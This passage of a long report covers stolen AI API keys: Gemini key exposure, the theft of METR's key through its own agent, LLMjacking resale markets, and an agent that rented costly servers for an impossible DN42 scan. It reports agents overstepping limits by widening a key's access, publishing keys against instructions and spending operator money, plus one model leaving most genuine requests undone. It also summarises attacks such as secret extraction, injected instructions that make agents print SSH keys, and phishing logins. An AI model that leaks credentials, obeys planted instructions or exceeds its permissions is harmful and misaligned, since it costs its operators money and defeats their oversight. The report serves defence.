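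Two people who joined the forum threads in sympathy had probably suffered ordinary key theft. The founder of the Indian startup wrote that the key belonged to an AI Studio account that no live product used. The owner of the business app, a self-described novice, had built it in AI Studio and used a built-in feature to send the code to GitHub. Keeping those keys secret would have prevented both losses, but the tyre shop had to expose its key to show the map.

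### What Google has changed

Google added spending caps in March 2026, according to its *Release notes*, and later that year it gradually restricted which keys Gemini accepts.

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Customers can set a monthly cap on a project's Gemini spending |
| 16 March | Caps apply to billing accounts as well |
| 7 May | Gemini blocks unrestricted keys that have gone unused for a long time |
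| 28 May | AI Studio creates all new keys as "auth keys" |
| 19 June | Gemini rejects every unrestricted key |
| 2 November | Firebase starts blocking Gemini requests from apps that can't prove they are genuine |

The 19 June change closed the route that the tyre shop's attackers had used, but it came nine days too late to protect the shop and almost seven months after Truffle Security's report. Google had a reason not to act immediately, because some customers were legitimately using unrestricted keys for Gemini and their software would have stopped working.

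Google had emailed customers to warn them of the deadline, but Lúcio received the warning only after the attack. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a customer who got the email looked through the keys in all of an organisation's projects but couldn't work out which one Google meant.

The block on unused keys seems to have missed the keys in both Maps cases. The tyre shop's key was presumably still loading maps, so it may not have counted as unused. The 2018 key came from a project that never launched and looks like the kind of key the block was meant for, but thieves apparently used it about a month after the block began. Google blocks keys that have been dormant for "an extended period", but its documentation doesn't specify how long that is or whether use with other services counts.

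Unlike the older standard key, an auth key is tied to a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person, so the customer can control what it may do. The key works only with Gemini by default, and Google says it can quickly shut off an auth key that its systems find leaked. But a thief who copies one can still use it to run up charges.

Google had also planned to reject all standard keys from September 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which logs edits to Google's documentation, recorded that Google removed the notice of this deadline on 26 September. Abbi Labs' guide, last updated on 29 November, says Gemini rejects only unrestricted standard keys, so restricted ones probably still work. Anyone who finds a public key could then use it to call Gemini if the developer has allowed the key to reach both Maps and Gemini. Firebase's documentation tells developers never to do this.

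The November change covers apps that call Gemini through Firebase. Each request must carry a token showing that it comes from the real app, so a copied key alone isn't enough. Developers whose older app versions can't produce the token may delay the change until 21 January 2027, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026).

A deleted Google key can also keep working for up to 23 minutes, according to PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows* (2026). Leon, by then at the security company Aikido, found this by deleting keys in ten trials. Google closed the report on this delay as "won't fix". If every request to the tyre shop's project cost the same, the first hour of the attack cost about $12,100, and 23 minutes at that rate would cost about $4,650.

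Google's documentation tells customers to treat a Gemini key like a password, keep it out of web pages and mobile apps, and restrict their old keys themselves. Customers also have to set their own spending cap. Lúcio wrote that Google offered no hard limit, but the optional project cap had been available for three months by the time of the attack. Someone who thinks of their key as a Google Maps key has little reason to look for it.

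The cap also acts with a delay of about ten minutes, and Google holds users "responsible for overages incurred during that period", according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. At the tyre shop's first-hour rate, ten minutes would have cost about $2,000. A $50 cap would therefore have left the shop with a bill of around $2,050 instead of $14,000, still a painful amount for a business that normally pays $44.

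### Authority that grows after a key is issued

A reviewer could reasonably have approved the tyre shop's key when Lúcio created it in 2021, because it gave access to cheap services and had to be public anyway. That review would have gone out of date on 27 December 2025, when an expensive new service was added to E(t). The key's own settings still looked the same as in 2021 throughout the 165 days between that date and the main attack. To notice the change, a reviewer would have had to check the key against the list of services enabled in the project.

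So customers should review old keys when the project changes. Before enabling a paid service, they need to know which existing keys will be able to use it and where those keys are. Google could check this more reliably than its customers can, since it holds both lists, and it could have warned Lúcio when AI Studio asked to enable Gemini.

Google's June change fixed this only for Gemini. As Abbi Labs notes, an unrestricted key works for every service enabled in its project, including services enabled later. According to Yankulin, Google's console no longer lets anyone create a completely unrestricted key, but this doesn't restrict the old ones. Another costly service that accepts such keys would create the same problem.

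Restricting a key to named services stops it from gaining access to others, but those services can add new features. In September 2026, Google added pages to its Gemini API documentation for a music model that writes full-length songs and an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. A key restricted to Gemini a year earlier presumably works for these paid features too, unless Google requires some further step.

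The key's own restrictions can also be loosened, and coding agents make this more likely. A guide from Abbi Labs, a company that sells scans for such mistakes, describes what can happen when a developer asks an agent to add an AI feature. The agent finds the Firebase key already in the project's settings, reuses it for Gemini and adds Gemini to the services the key can access. The feature works, but anyone who copies the public key can now run up Gemini charges. The guide gives no figures on how often this happens. But an agent with permission to edit keys could make the change in seconds, and a developer who checks only whether the feature works would not notice.

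Yankulin recommends creating each new key in a project used for nothing else. If Lúcio had built the tyre tool in a separate project, enabling Gemini there would not have given the map key access to Gemini, even though the map key had no restrictions.

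## The theft of METR's key through one of its own agents

In a post of 31 August 2026, METR described how a thief got its API key by asking one of its agents for it. The key was private, unlike the tyre shop's map key, which the shop had to publish.

In March, a METR researcher ran agents on a personal server rented from AWS and directed them through a web dashboard. The researcher made the dashboard public but required a Google login. An AI had written much of the code (METR calls it "vibe-coded"), and a bug silently turned off the login check. For several days, anyone who found the site could give the agents instructions.

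METR calls this a fail-open vulnerability, meaning that the control lets everyone through when it breaks. METR hasn't published the exact fault, but a login check fails open if, for example, the site skips it whenever a setting is missing. Such bugs are easy to miss because the site keeps working for its intended users. If the check had failed closed, letting nobody through, the researcher would have been locked out and would probably have fixed it the same day.

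METR suspects the attacker found the site through certificate transparency logs. These are public lists of the encryption certificates that websites obtain, so a new site appears in them soon after it goes up. An attacker can search the lists for names that suggest language models or agents, then check whether any of those sites are open.

The attacker got the model key from an agent and also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a server, to be able to return. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits with a commercial value of $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that METR did not lose this money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

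The broken login let the attacker in, but the decisive flaw was that the agent could read its own key. Shutting down METR's server would otherwise have ended the attacker's access to the models, but the key worked from any computer, whether or not the server was running. Because METR keeps separate credentials for public and unreleased models, the stolen key worked only with public ones, which limited the damage.

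### Why METR took three weeks to notice

The first of METR's three reasons is that heavy use is normal for it. Its staff were also used to strange rate-limit errors when testing unreleased models, and many of those errors were unrelated to heavy use.

The second is that METR's internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. When a thief pushes an account to its rate limit, the refused requests can be the clearest sign of trouble, and some of the people at METR who might have recognised that sign couldn't see it.

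Third, METR's tokens were free. A paying customer eventually runs out of prepaid credit, reaches a card limit or gets an alarming invoice. METR had no such check on spending and couldn't cap the key's usage.

These reasons apply to most organisations that run agents at scale. Suppose an organisation's daily spending has a standard deviation of σ, and it sets an alert at 3σ above the average. A theft that adds much less than 3σ a day will usually go unnoticed. METR's thief used about $28,600 worth of credits a day. METR's post doesn't give its normal usage, but if σ were $20,000, the theft would add only 1.4σ. Ordinary use would produce a rise that large about one day in 13. Averaging spending over a week or two would help, but a large evaluation can also last that long.

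Watching each key separately works better. If an organisation has N keys whose use varies independently, each with a standard deviation of s, the total has a standard deviation of

σ = s × √N

With 100 keys, the smallest theft that an alert on a single key can detect is therefore a tenth the size of the smallest that an alert on the total can detect. The advantage is greater if the keys tend to be busy at the same time, because then the total varies even more. But this only works if each key has one purpose, because use of a key shared by a whole team varies as much as the team's activity.

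The provider may also notice unusual activity that the customer misses. In October 2026, an intruder took 29 keys from Comet, a company that makes a platform for testing AI applications. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an AI provider alerted Comet to the unusual activity. A provider can compare the source, content and number of requests.

Once METR realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, it traced the theft to the researcher's server, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. It later made several broader changes:

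- It tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on personal machines.
- It now requires a security review before a researcher puts an application on the public internet.
- It added spending alerts to keys "where possible" and started monitoring keys for unusual use.
- It expanded its logging and removed alerts that were mostly noise.
- It shortened the life of its credentials and narrowed some permissions.

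The rule on personal machines and the security review would probably have prevented this theft. The alerts would have helped less, for the reasons above. None of the changes METR lists would stop an agent from revealing a key it can read.

### How often agents reveal secrets

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports the closest test to METR's case. The researchers gave 363 models a random 16-character code in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model, and told them never to reveal it. An attacking agent, which a researcher steered for much of the test, then tried to get the code out of each model through ordinary chat. It got the code from 296 models, 116 of them with its first method, a single message. Another 50 did not reveal the code, and the remaining 17 couldn't be tested.

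The newest models did much better. None of the GPT-6 models in the test gave up the code, and neither did Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 did. Toward the end, the attackers held about 2,700 more conversations, mainly with the models that had resisted so far, and got one more code.

Serpa and colleagues counted a model as broken if it failed once in any number of tries, so their figure isn't the chance that a given request succeeds. It's still the right measure for a key, since a thief needs to get the key only once. The test may also exaggerate the problem because the prompt didn't say what the code was for. A model might guard a string more carefully if it knew the string was an API key.

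An attacker who can't talk to the agent can try prompt injection. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put a rule in the instruction file that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The rule told the agent to add code that would print the user's private SSH key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in eight of ten trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Ten trials can't rule out occasional failures, because a model that complied 10% of the time would have about a 35% chance of refusing all ten times.

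Opus also left the rule in the file when the researchers ran several sessions in a row, so a weaker model could have obeyed it later. Haiku's compliance rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last, apparently because the code it had already written made the rule look normal.

Larger tests have covered harmful actions in general, not only leaked secrets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through planted text. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. However, participants could see the agent's conversation, which real attackers usually can't.

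Even 0.5% is too high for protecting a key if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.005 probability of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

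*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which success rates were near 100%. These rates depend heavily on which attacks are counted, so the difference should not be read as a measure of progress. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the later competition, and 53% worked against one of the Qwen models.

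Agents also hand credentials to fake websites. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with made-up account details on genuine and fraudulent login pages. In one setting, the user told the agent to log in at a particular address. In the other, the user only asked it to sort an inbox that contained a message with a link.

| Model | Leaked when told to log in | Leaked when sorting an inbox | Genuine requests left undone when sorting an inbox |
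|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

A seventh model, the small, old Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in 76.7% of the runs where the user told it to log in. Low leak rates in the inbox setting don't necessarily mean that a model handled requests well. Opus 4.8 leaked almost nothing there, but it also left nearly nine in ten genuine requests undone. Giving the agents each service's official address and telling them to check against it worked better for most models. For GPT-5-mini, it cut leaks in the login setting from 71.9% to 22.4% and increased the number of genuine logins.

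Agents can leak sensitive data even without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave three agents 12 routine office and personal tasks, and none completed all of them both correctly and safely. That study covered all kinds of sensitive data, while a test by the password manager company 1Password focused on credentials. In that test, a user asked an agent to forward meeting notes with passwords and access keys buried in them, and all eight models sent the notes without a warning, according to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*. After 1Password gave the models a short security guide, six of the eight reliably refused.

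An agent can also publish a key while writing code. In a forum post titled *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a physician building a medical app reported that Google's coding agent Antigravity put a Gemini key into the app's public web code. The physician had told the agent to flag unsafe practices, but it gave no warning, and strangers ran up about $6,700 in charges. This is one user's account, and the physician accepts responsibility for deploying the code.

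The operator may not know the agent has seen a key. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent to do a particular job. They found 1,708 security problems in 520 of them, and 73.5% of these came from debugging output. A developer's script prints a credential to help with troubleshooting, and the agent's software feeds everything the script prints back to the model. The credential is then part of the conversation, and the agent could repeat it to anyone who asks.

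### Keeping the key away from the agent

The more reliable fix is to make sure the agent never has the key. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key and adds it to the agent's requests. (When it sits between the agent and the service and passes traffic along, engineers also call it a proxy.) For a model key, it works like this:

1. The operator gives the real key to the broker and keeps it off the agent's machine.
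2. The agent sends its request to the broker with no key, or with a placeholder.
3. The broker checks that the request comes from a permitted agent and is going to a permitted service.
4. The broker adds the real key and sends the request on over an encrypted connection.
5. The service replies to the broker, which passes the answer back without the key.

If someone persuades this agent to reveal its key, the agent can give away only the placeholder. It still needs a credential to prove its identity to the broker, and an attacker could steal that credential. But the operator can make the credential work only at the broker and only from the agent's machine.

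METR's attacker could log in to the server directly. An intruder with full control of a machine can read the memory of every program on it, so a broker running on that server might not have protected the key.

Adding a key to a request is simple when the service expects it in a header, but AWS customers sign each request with their secret key and never send the key itself. *AWS Security Digest 260* describes a proxy that gives the agent a fake AWS key. The agent signs its request with the fake key, and the proxy checks that signature and signs the request again with the real one. The proxy also logs which actions the agent took.

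The best brokers tie each key to one destination. Researchers at Corvic AI tested this on their own company's product in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They ran code where an agent's code would run and looked for the key in the program's settings, in common storage locations and in the requests the code prepared. They didn't find it, yet a request to GitHub was still authenticated. Requests to other sites carried no key. All 16 checks passed, but this was a modest test run by the vendor, and it didn't cover redirects or an attack on the permitted site.

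One connection in the same test failed without revealing its key. The broker had the key for an economic data service but put it in the wrong part of the request, so the service refused the request.

Tying a key to one destination would also prevent many of the leaks in CredLeakBench. The agents often sent passwords to the right address over an unencrypted connection. Opus 4.8 did this in 90.6% of such cases when told to log in. A broker can require encryption every time. 1Password sells a similar product for website logins. According to 1Password, Claude requests access, the user approves, and the software fills in the password without showing it to the model.

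Short-lived credentials also help. The operator's system issues the agent a credential that expires after a short period, such as an hour, and replaces it while the agent is still working. If a thief copies one and can't renew it, the spending stops when it expires. At the average rate of the METR theft, a thief would have spent about $1,190 in an hour. But a thief who still controls the agent's machine can collect each new credential, so the operator also has to be able to cut the machine off. Where a service offers only long-lived keys, a broker can hold the key and issue its own short-lived credentials to the agents.

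### Misuse through the agent

A broker protects the key, but an attacker who controls an agent can still use the service that the key gives access to. If METR had used a broker and the login had still failed to keep the attacker out, the attacker could have kept telling the agents to call models, and the broker would have added the key to every request. This might have been slower and less convenient than having the key, and the attacker probably couldn't have passed the key on to others for resale.

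Like the provider, the broker can't detect whose instructions the agent is following, because every request comes from the same permitted agent. Corvic's researchers scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding their broker. The score for a key pasted into a chat fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only to 12, and the score for a connection with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that uses a key through a broker can still rent large servers if the key allows it.

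An operator can reduce this risk by having the broker refuse requests the agent doesn't need for its job, such as calls to expensive models or unusually large batches. Every request passes through the broker before reaching the service, so the broker can also count requests and stop forwarding them at a limit. METR could have set such a limit even though its provider offered no way to cap the key's usage.

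## The resale market for stolen model access

Resale raises the rate of loss from a stolen key. A thief who sells access can run up charges for hundreds of customers instead of one person's projects, and the victim's own quota may be the only limit left. Resale also gives thieves a reason to go on collecting keys after they have enough for themselves.

### From a worst-case estimate to real bills

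The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, in a report on thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run Claude and other models. Its warning that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day was a calculation, not a bill. Sysdig assumed that the thief ran Claude 2 around the clock in four AWS regions (groups of data centres, each with its own quota) and used the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each. For the price it took $0.016 per thousand tokens, halfway between the input price of $0.008 and the output price of $0.024:

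(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

A real thief would need enough work to fill all four quotas every minute of the day. Chat requests also tend to contain more input than output, so their average price would be below the midpoint.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day, because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus could cost two to three times as much. Sysdig had observed a burst of 61,000 requests to Bedrock within three hours on 11 July and another of 15,000 on 24 July. Before that, thieves had sent a few hundred a day. Sysdig reported a tenfold rise in requests during July, but the two bursts made up about 89% of the 85,000 or so requests it recorded over several months, so the rise may reflect a few busy thieves more than a general trend.

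Sysdig also saw early signs of a trade in stolen access, with some thieves selling it to people whom providers had banned or who lived in countries under sanctions. In the retrospective *LLMjacking*, Sysdig strategist Morin (2026) adds that some thieves used intermediary servers that pooled several victims' accounts and hid the stolen credentials from users. Morin presents the market's later growth as proof that the early predictions were right. Sysdig has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools to detect such attacks, but the later evidence comes mostly from other organisations.

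### Finding, checking and reselling access

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran decoy servers that looked like AI servers somebody had left open to the internet. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. Pillar traced part of this traffic to an operation that worked in three stages:

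1. **Finding.** Scanners search the internet for AI servers that don't require a login. Some public search engines list such servers, so the operation may not have needed scanners of its own.
2. **Checking.** Two to eight hours later on average, a machine tied to a website called silver.inc tests whether the server works, which models it offers and how good the answers are.
3. **Reselling.** Silver.inc advertises discounted access to more than 30 model providers on the chat services Discord and Telegram, and takes payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

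These stages are separate jobs, but it isn't clear how many people did them. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three linked actors, while Cohen and Fogel attribute the whole chain to one person with several aliases. The delay of a few hours fits either explanation, because anyone can watch the public scan results and act on them.

The total of 35,000 says little about the size of the resale trade. A session is an attempt on a decoy, not a theft from a victim, and one scanner can produce thousands of them. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for MCP servers, which connect models to tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and silver.inc. (Their average of 972 attacks a day doesn't fit the total either. It would take 36 days to reach 35,000 at that rate,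 and over 40 days the average is 875.)

The decoys provide better evidence about method, because they show that somebody connected to a reseller was systematically testing open servers. They don't show that silver.inc went on to sell access to the servers that passed. If a real owner's open server runs a free model on the owner's hardware, strangers take computing time and perhaps data, but there is no charge per token. The owner gets a large bill only if they rent the hardware by the hour or the server passes requests on to a paid model.

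### Google's report and the Jet Night case

The best evidence of large losses comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business. Mandiant investigated several cases during 2026 in financial services, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), Google observed fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. Sysdig had estimated charges of $100,000 a day about two years earlier.

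Google also observed that some groups break into companies and steal access, while others run what it calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access from many victims and sell it to subscribers. A mixer gives each customer a separate account, tracks their usage and forwards their requests through whichever stolen credentials still work. Customers never see the stolen keys, and their requests appear to the model provider only as traffic on the victims' accounts.

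Google's clearest example is a mixer called Jet Night, which sells unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably because victims noticed the thefts and revoked their keys.

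Google ties its most expensive case to Jet Night, as the press coverage suggests. In that case, someone made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. The published accounts differ on who made the calls. Markovic describes a supplier who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, whereas Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, writes that Jet Night made the calls itself. Markovic's version fits better with the division of labour that Google describes.

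If the whole cost arose in those eight hours, the averages are:

$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call

$1,000,000 ÷ 8 hours = $125,000 an hour

These figures are rough, since Google gives the number of calls as a minimum, the time as a maximum and the cost as slightly under $1 million. But $125,000 an hour is more than 70 times the rate at which the Mexican startup lost money. This case differs from the tyre shop's in the price of each call. The shop's attackers sent about eight times as many requests a second in their first hour, but each request cost only about 2.4 cents on average.

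At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, a $2 call could contain 200,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output. People rarely write that much in a chat, but a coding agent that re-sends its whole conversation at every step can easily reach it. The calls may therefore have come from coding agents, but this is only a guess, because Google doesn't name the models that the thieves used.

The averages also suggest that the victim was a large customer. Half a million calls of that length in eight hours would use about 208 million input tokens a minute, roughly 400 times what Anthropic allows on its lowest standard tier. Either the victim had very high limits, or the thieves spread the calls over many accounts and regions, or some of the cost built up outside the eight hours. At $125,000 an hour, spending would exceed a hard cap by about $21,000 if billing lagged by ten minutes.

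Other thieves worked around limits by creating new identities. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts inside a victim's cloud. The attacker also tracked the cost on the victim's billing page, which the victim was watching less closely.

Most of the thieves in Google's cases got in with general cloud credentials, not model keys. A cloud credential with broad permissions can switch on services that its owner has never used. In several incidents, the thieves activated the victim's first AI service. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), a security engineer's guide to the report, names Bedrock and the Gemini API as examples. Sysdig had seen thieves try to switch on unused services in 2024. A company that has no AI projects, and therefore no alerts on AI spending, can still receive a six-figure bill for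 AI. It can prevent this by blocking model services throughout its cloud account until somebody needs them.

Duggan notes that some attackers turned limited keys into administrator access by exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to several models. A credential broker is a similar program, and one that holds all of an organisation's real keys is worth more to a thief than any single agent. An operator who uses a broker to protect keys from agents has to protect the broker at least as carefully.

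Google's figures don't show how common these losses are because, as Duggan points out, Google doesn't report the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss. The published sums are the large cases it chose to show. Google sells Mandiant's services to companies that fear such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger. It also sells model access, and most of its advice is about what customers should do, such as scanning their code, restricting their keys and setting quotas. A provider has less reason to ask why it let a customer who had never used a model run up $100,000 in a day. Still, investigators saw the charges behind these sums, so they are stronger evidence than Sysdig's calculations or Pillar's decoys.

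### Who gains and who pays

Suppose thieves sell model access with a list price of L, and their customers pay a fraction b of that price. Then the victim's bill is L, the thieves and resellers share b × L, and the customers save (1 − b) × L compared with buying the access legitimately.

Jet Night charges a flat monthly fee, so its b depends on how much each subscriber uses. If it paid list price, a $60 subscription would cover only 30 of the $2 calls, and it would need nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the $1 million that one victim was charged.

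Prices for access sold by the token come from a neighbouring market of relays, services that pass requests from customers in mainland China to American models. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays. The ten cheapest sold access at median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%, so b was between about 0.02 and 0.06. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

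If a mixer sold at those prices, $1 million of stolen use would bring in $22,000 to $59,000. The victim would lose 17 to 45 times as much as the criminals took in. The trade can still be profitable because the thieves pay almost nothing for what they sell, though they need some computers and time to find new keys as the old ones stop working. Customers will also use far more at these prices than at list price, since a task that isn't worth $2 may well be worth five cents.

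Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys, because its price is so low. The price alone is weak evidence, because a reseller could also keep prices low by exploiting free trials or sharing subscriptions, without stealing from any particular customer. Lenhard came across the relays while working on a service that routes requests to models, and describes merchants who supply them with accounts. Before that, Lenhard had dealt with people who opened accounts in bulk to collect free credits. The 500,000 calls are stronger evidence against Jet Night, because they ran on stolen credentials.

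Whoever steals a key for resale has good reason to use it quickly, because the owner could revoke it at any time and whatever the thief hasn't sold by then is worthless. This may explain why some thefts appear as sudden spikes. But if nobody is watching the key, the thief earns more by staying below the level that triggers an alarm. The slow theft from METR lasted three weeks. A mixer can use both kinds of key because it can spread its traffic over many keys.

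Pooling also means that an individual victim has little effect on the market. Revoking a key ends that victim's losses, but the mixer moves its customers to another key, and they may not notice the switch. The service goes down only when many keys fail at once.

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to prefer this business to cryptojacking, the secret mining of cryptocurrency on a victim's machines. Cryptojacking drains computing power gradually, and the speed of the machines limits the thief. A thief with a model key can use the provider's machines instead, up to whatever the victim's account allows.

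### Who buys stolen access

The obvious reason to buy stolen access is its low price, and some customers may not realise it is stolen. David describes Reddit posts offering unlimited premium AI for around $20 a month. Such an offer looks much like a discount subscription, and the customer does get answers from real models. The customer also takes a risk, because all the requests pass through the reseller's computers, where the reseller can read them.

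Other customers can't buy access legally where they live. One prompt that Sysdig recorded in 2024 came from a student at a Russian university who was using Claude on a stolen AWS account. The student's final project was a chatbot to tell other students their timetables and grades. Amazon and other companies had restricted their services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The relays that Lenhard studied meet a similar demand in China.

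Some buyers want stolen access mainly because the account belongs to someone else, so the provider can't easily identify them and they lose nothing if it bans the account. About 95% of the prompts in Sysdig's sample were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as a character in a story, and most of it was sexual. The sample probably overstates the share of these hobbyists, because Sysdig could read prompts only when logging was on, and more careful criminals avoid accounts with logging or switch it off.

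Anonymous access is also useful for crime. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that securing these accounts would protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". An agent that searches for weaknesses in other people's systems uses many tokens, but on a stolen account its operator pays little for them and leaves no billing details. Published coverage of Google's report doesn't include figures on how much of the resold access is used for such attacks.

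### Microsoft's lawsuit against resellers

Pillar described silver.inc as the first documented LLMjacking marketplace whose operator researchers had identified, though Microsoft had named members of a similar business almost a year earlier. On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists claims under laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and organised crime, as well as claims of trespass and interference with contracts or business under Virginia law.

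Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network whose members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts. Some members wrote tools to get around the models' safeguards, and others adapted these tools and sold access, often at several price levels. Buyers used it mainly to make sexual images, including images of celebrities without their consent. They were therefore paying for a way around the safeguards, which an ordinary subscription would not have given them, as well as for the use of someone else's account.

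In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleged that one defendant also ran similar software for Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the network's intermediary servers had more than 3,500 users, and suggested that the thefts from Azure might run into millions of dollars. These claims are unverified, and Microsoft suspected that several of the people who wrote to its lawyers were members of the network trying to shift the blame.

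The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the seizure became public on 10 January 2025. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries. No final judgment or conviction seems to have been reported.

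Microsoft wrote that the seizure had disrupted the network and deterred its members, some of whom began to accuse one another. The seizure may well have stopped that group for a time, but silver.inc was operating openly a year later and was still online when Pillar published its findings. Lawsuits are slow, and judgments are hard to enforce against people in several countries who can register a new website in minutes.

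## The agent that rented servers to scan DN42, and who pays such a bill

In the DN42 case of May 2026, the agent spent thousands of dollars of its operator's money on servers that never did any of the work. Nobody had stolen a key. The operator blamed the agent and wanted the money back.

DN42, short for Decentralized Network 42, is a private network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet. They link their machines over encrypted connections and use the same protocols as large internet providers. To join, a newcomer reads a guide and submits a request to add their details to a shared registry. Volunteers review these requests.

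Almost all the evidence comes from Lan Tian, a network engineer who published the agent's messages and the members' chat logs. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, points out that outsiders can't check the most important records, because one requires a login and another is missing from the public archive. Many people saw the messages to DN42, but nobody has published the invoice, so the size of the bill is one anonymous person's claim. One member thought the agent's first message looked like a scam, and the operator later asked for cryptocurrency.

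### What the agent did

On 9 May, the agent opened a ticket on DN42's code-hosting site. It said that its user wanted an index of the network and that its instructions didn't let it write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it instead. It said its deadline was the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

A volunteer closed the ticket, and members told the agent to read the guide and ask its owner for permission. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), the operator agreed, and the agent then submitted a registration request describing its plan. The agent would rent five m8g.12xlarge servers from AWS and scan the network every hour by sending a message to each address to see which ones answer. Each server has 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, according to AWS, so the five together could send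 slightly more than the 100 gigabits per second the agent wanted.

No number of servers could have carried out this plan. The agent proposed to scan a block of addresses called fd00::/8, in which the first 8 of the 128 bits are fixed and the other 120 can vary. The smallest useful message takes up about 86 bytes on the wire, so a 100-gigabit connection can send roughly 145 million a second. A full scan would therefore take

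2¹²⁰ ÷ 145,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁰ years.

Scanning even one ordinary local network within the block, with 2⁶⁴ addresses, would take about 4,000 years. It would be more sensible to scan only the addresses in use, and the agent could have used the network's routes and registry to narrow these down. One member pointed out on the first day that tools for browsing the registry already existed.

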